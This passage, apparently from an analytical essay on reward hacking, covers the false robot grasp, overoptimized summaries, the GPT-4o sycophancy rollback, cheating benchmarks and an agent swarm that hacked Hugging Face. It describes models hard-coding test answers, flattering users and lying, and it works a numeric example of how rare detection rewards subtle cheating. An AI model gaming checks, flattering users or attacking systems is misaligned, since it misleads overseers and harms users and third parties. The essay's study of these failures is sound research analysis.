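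Neither essay bases its argument on the robot or the summarizers. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) make the link explicit in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, citing both the false grasp and the overoptimized summaries as early examples of reward hacking. They expect reward hacking to become harder to prevent when policies develop situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge of what they are and how people train and check them.

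Ngo and Cotra both warn that punishing bad behavior may only make it subtler. Suppose honest work earns 1 point, while cheating earns 2 if nobody notices and −2 if somebody does. Judges notice crude cheating 90% of the time and subtle cheating 10% of the time. Crude cheating then earns −1.6 on average and subtle cheating earns 1.6, so training removes crude cheating but favors subtle cheating over honest work. Honest work would score higher than both if the penalty for getting caught were above 8 points. If judges notice subtle cheating only 1% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 98 points.

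The 2017 robot supports only the first step of this argument, that judges can approve of a failure. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge the need for caution when reasoning about behavior that nobody has yet cleanly observed.

### Small faults with ordinary repairs

The optimistic view starts from how researchers resolved these episodes: they added white lines to the robot's scene, collected fresh labels for the Atari agents, trained their labelers better and fixed the sign error. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) report in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference training then became the main way to prepare language models for release, including GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2-Chat. They add that models trained this way still invented facts, revealed private information and flattered their users.

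Jan Leike worked on the 2017 and 2018 Atari experiments and later joined the AI company Anthropic. He makes a more recent case for optimism in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). In early 2025 he had been nervous because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were behaving badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tests, and OpenAI's o3 "lies a lot". By the end of the year, he thought developers could manage such problems while continuing to scale up the training.

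His main evidence comes from automated audits. One language model puts another through a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and a third judges the second model's behavior. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better aligned in September 2025 than Anthropic's models from May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. A fairly simple set of new training data had reduced one category of misbehavior, agentic misalignment, to "essentially 0".

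Leike calls the audits very imperfect. The auditor and the judge are also language models, so they may miss some of the same things as the model they are testing. He also says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what current models produce. His team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers.

People disagree less about current models than one might expect. Despite its title, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". The dispute is mostly about whether success with models that people can check is much evidence about models they can't check.

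### Different faults, different forecasts

Casper and colleagues sort the problems of preference training by where they arise and by whether they are tractable or fundamental. Researchers could address a tractable problem within preference training, but fully solving a fundamental one would require a different kind of method. The table applies these categories to the five main episodes. Casper and colleagues discuss the false grasp explicitly and cite the 2020 summaries under reward hacking. The other placements follow from their descriptions.

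| Episode | Closest problem in the survey | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| False grasp | Judges see only part of the situation | Tractable |
| Copied sentences | Judges lack time, attention or care | Tractable |
| Atari near misses | The reward model generalizes badly from correct labels | Fundamental |
| Overoptimized summaries | The policy optimizes an imperfect reward | Fundamental |
| Sign error | None | – |

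These categories make it hard to count the episodes as five examples of one trend, because the problems need different fixes. Testing for a reversed sign does not help a judge with a bad view, nor does a better view help a reward model trained without examples of near misses. A "fundamental" problem also need not grow with the size of the system. Casper and colleagues consider bad generalization a borderline case, because better sampling can reduce it.

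They still recommend adding other safeguards to preference training, and do not use the categories to argue for optimism. They cite *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, which found that more capable agents were more likely to exploit a flawed reward.

The distinction between tractable and fundamental problems is also less clear than it appears in the table. Casper and colleagues call the false grasp tractable because designers can give judges all the information that the policy receives. But they note that judges with too little time or attention may still miss what they are shown. A second camera would probably have exposed the false grasp, but a reviewer given a million lines of code may never find the fault, even with all the information. The survey classifies tasks that are too hard for people to judge as a fundamental problem. Giving judges more information therefore works least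 well on the kind of task that worries Christiano and Cotra.

### Do errors shrink as reward models grow?

Larger reward models withstood more optimization in the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, while a larger policy made little difference. This supports the optimistic view. The finding about more capable agents supports the opposite view, but the two results are compatible because the first came from improving the reward model and the second from making the agent more capable without fixing the flaw in its reward. Developers usually improve both the reward model and the agent, so the outcome depends on which improves faster.

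The earlier example with random errors gives a rough idea of how much a more accurate reward model helps. An agent that tried 10 worthless behaviors found one that the reward model overrated by about 1.5 points. If a better reward model halves every error, the agent has to try about 600 behaviors to find one overrated by as much. That improvement depends on the errors being random and independent. A consistent error, such as scoring every near miss as a hit, may remain even when the average error falls a lot.

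*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) shows that such blind spots still occur when the judge is a language model. The paper describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to write stories, using rewards from an AI judge that followed a rubric. After the standard version of this training, a measure of repeated phrases rose from 11.5 to 13.6. Stray tokens also appeared in the text, including a string of symbols in the first sentence of one story, which a human reader would notice immediately.

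A modified method that compared stories in pairs and changed the training in stages reduced the repetition score to 7.5, below the original model's. There was therefore a way to work around the blind spot, at least in this setting. The model was small by the standards of 2026, so the experiment does not show how often a much larger judge would make such mistakes.

### Do people notice failures on harder tasks?

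In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike argued that "evaluation is easier than generation" for many important tasks. Most people can tell whether a soup tastes good, even if they couldn't have made it. If this also holds for advanced work, human judges can supervise systems that do it better than they can.

The risk of exploitation depends on how hard it is to judge success compared with faking it. Recognizing a real grasp on video was easier than programming one, but the robot still got approval because faking a grasp was easier than either. People can also misjudge written work. In a 2022 study cited by Casper and colleagues, people reviewing a model's summaries with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors. Wen and colleagues later found that training a model could make people accept more of its wrong answers, although critics dispute how far that result applies.

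A ChatGPT failure in April 2025 bears on the same question at a much larger scale. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, the language model behind the chatbot, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

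OpenAI gave a fuller account three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company said it trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data.

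Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The new signal from user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

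A useful signal can change the outcome even at a low weight. Suppose the primary signal prefers an honest answer to a flattering one by 0.1 points, and the thumbs signal prefers the flattering one by 0.5. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the total weight, the honest answer leads by 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04 points. At 20%, the flattering answer leads by 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02. The switch happens at a weight of one sixth. (These numbers are invented, because OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

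Several kinds of tests missed the problem before launch:

- The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, a small share of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. Sycophancy was not an explicit part of their assignment, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

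OpenAI had to decide whether to trust the good test results or the testers' impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when the problem is hard to measure and the A/B tests look good.

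This was partly an evaluator error, because users preferred some of the agreeable answers. OpenAI's choice of weights then gave that preference more influence. The company did not explain how it turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback into rewards, so the contribution of any reward model error is unknown. The A/B tests were a weak safeguard because they relied partly on the same feedback as the training. Casper and colleagues had warned two years earlier that using human approval for both training and evaluation makes both fail in the same cases.

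The faulty model passed every numerical test, and the problem became obvious only when a very large number of people used it. Optimists can point out that the fault lasted only a few days. In a blog post, the software developer Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to "a good outage postmortem", the report engineers write after a service goes down. But users could recognize flattery fairly easily. A subtler error, such as slightly overconfident medical advice, might produce the same good test results and far fewer complaints.

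### When a program gives the reward

Much of the training of the newest models no longer depends on human preferences. A program can run code against tests, or compare a math answer with the known solution, and use the result as the reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that the most advanced models typically receive this kind of training, using methods that their developers keep secret. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a model's behavior comes from optimizing a reward.

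An automatic check has no learned reward model to exploit, but it can still have loopholes. A coding test may accept a program that hard-codes the expected answers without solving the problem. This is closer to the boat that circled in the lagoon than to the overoptimized summaries, so measurements of such cheating are only indirect evidence about learned rewards.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave language models tasks that required software tools and measured how often they exploited a flaw in the setup. The table shows the results for five of the models.

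| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 76.1% | 0.8% |

The models that completed the most tasks in the benchmark cheated the least, which is evidence against a simple rule that more capable models exploit more. But the highest cheating rate was 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that developed its reasoning through reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, compares it with the related DeepSeek-V3, at 0.6%. The survey describes this as suggestive evidence that the additional training increased exploitation, but only in one family of models and on one set of tasks, and it draws no general conclusion about scale.

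The effect of task difficulty is also unclear. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text games where cheating could be verified. In most cases, the models cheated more as the games became harder. Instructions to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and models that remembered earlier games tended to cheat again once they had started.

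*Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of small models trained on automatic checks, found lower cheating rates on a difficult set of programming problems than on an easier one. The paper suggests that hard problems may also make cheating harder. The two results are compatible if hard tasks favor cheating by making honest success rarer, but also hinder the forms of cheating that require skill.

The same study found a pattern like the 2020 curve. In two models, cheating began when the true reward stopped improving, and in two others it began as the true reward fell. The pattern can therefore occur with automatic checks as well as learned rewards, but the models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show what happens in the largest systems.

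In a more dramatic case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in 2026. Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation organization METR, co-wrote an independent investigation by METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research with two other people. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, she said the incident "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get".

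The attack on another company is more relevant to Cotra's wider concern about what capable systems may do once they can act outside a laboratory. It does not show that the pattern of 2017 to 2020 has persisted, because attacking a company is a different kind of failure from earning a high score on a learned reward.

### Is an anecdote without a rate evidence?

A single case can refute the claim that something never happens, but it can't show how often it happens or whether it is becoming more common. OpenAI's account is consistent with one false grasp in three runs, which would suggest a common problem, and with one in 300, which would suggest a rare one.

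Retelling can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Ngo and colleagues describe a claw that should have grabbed a ball and credit OpenAI, while Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand and credit a later collection of examples, so a reader could easily count the same episode twice. Ngo and colleagues also cite the 2020 summaries as evidence that language models "frequently" exploit learned rewards. But those summaries came from a deliberate stress test, which doesn't show how often such exploitation happens in normal use.

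The Atari experiments come closer to measuring how often exploitation happens, because new agents exploited the frozen reward model in three of nine games. Even if the nine games were a random sample of all such games, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 70%. The three games in which agents exploited the reward model were also the three that the researchers had chosen for being difficult to explore.

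*EvalSafetyGap* says a report on reward hacking should state what counts as one case, whether the system could inspect the tests or scoring code, the number of independent runs, how the researchers identified an exploit, and whether the behavior continued after they closed the loophole. The account of the false grasp includes almost none of this. Recent benchmarks include much more, but they measure different things, and the survey warns against combining their results into one rate.

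A low cheating rate on a benchmark is also limited evidence. If a model cheats in none of 1,000 independent test runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a model that performs a million similar tasks a day would cheat about 3,000 times a day. The calculation covers only the kinds of cheating that the benchmark can detect.
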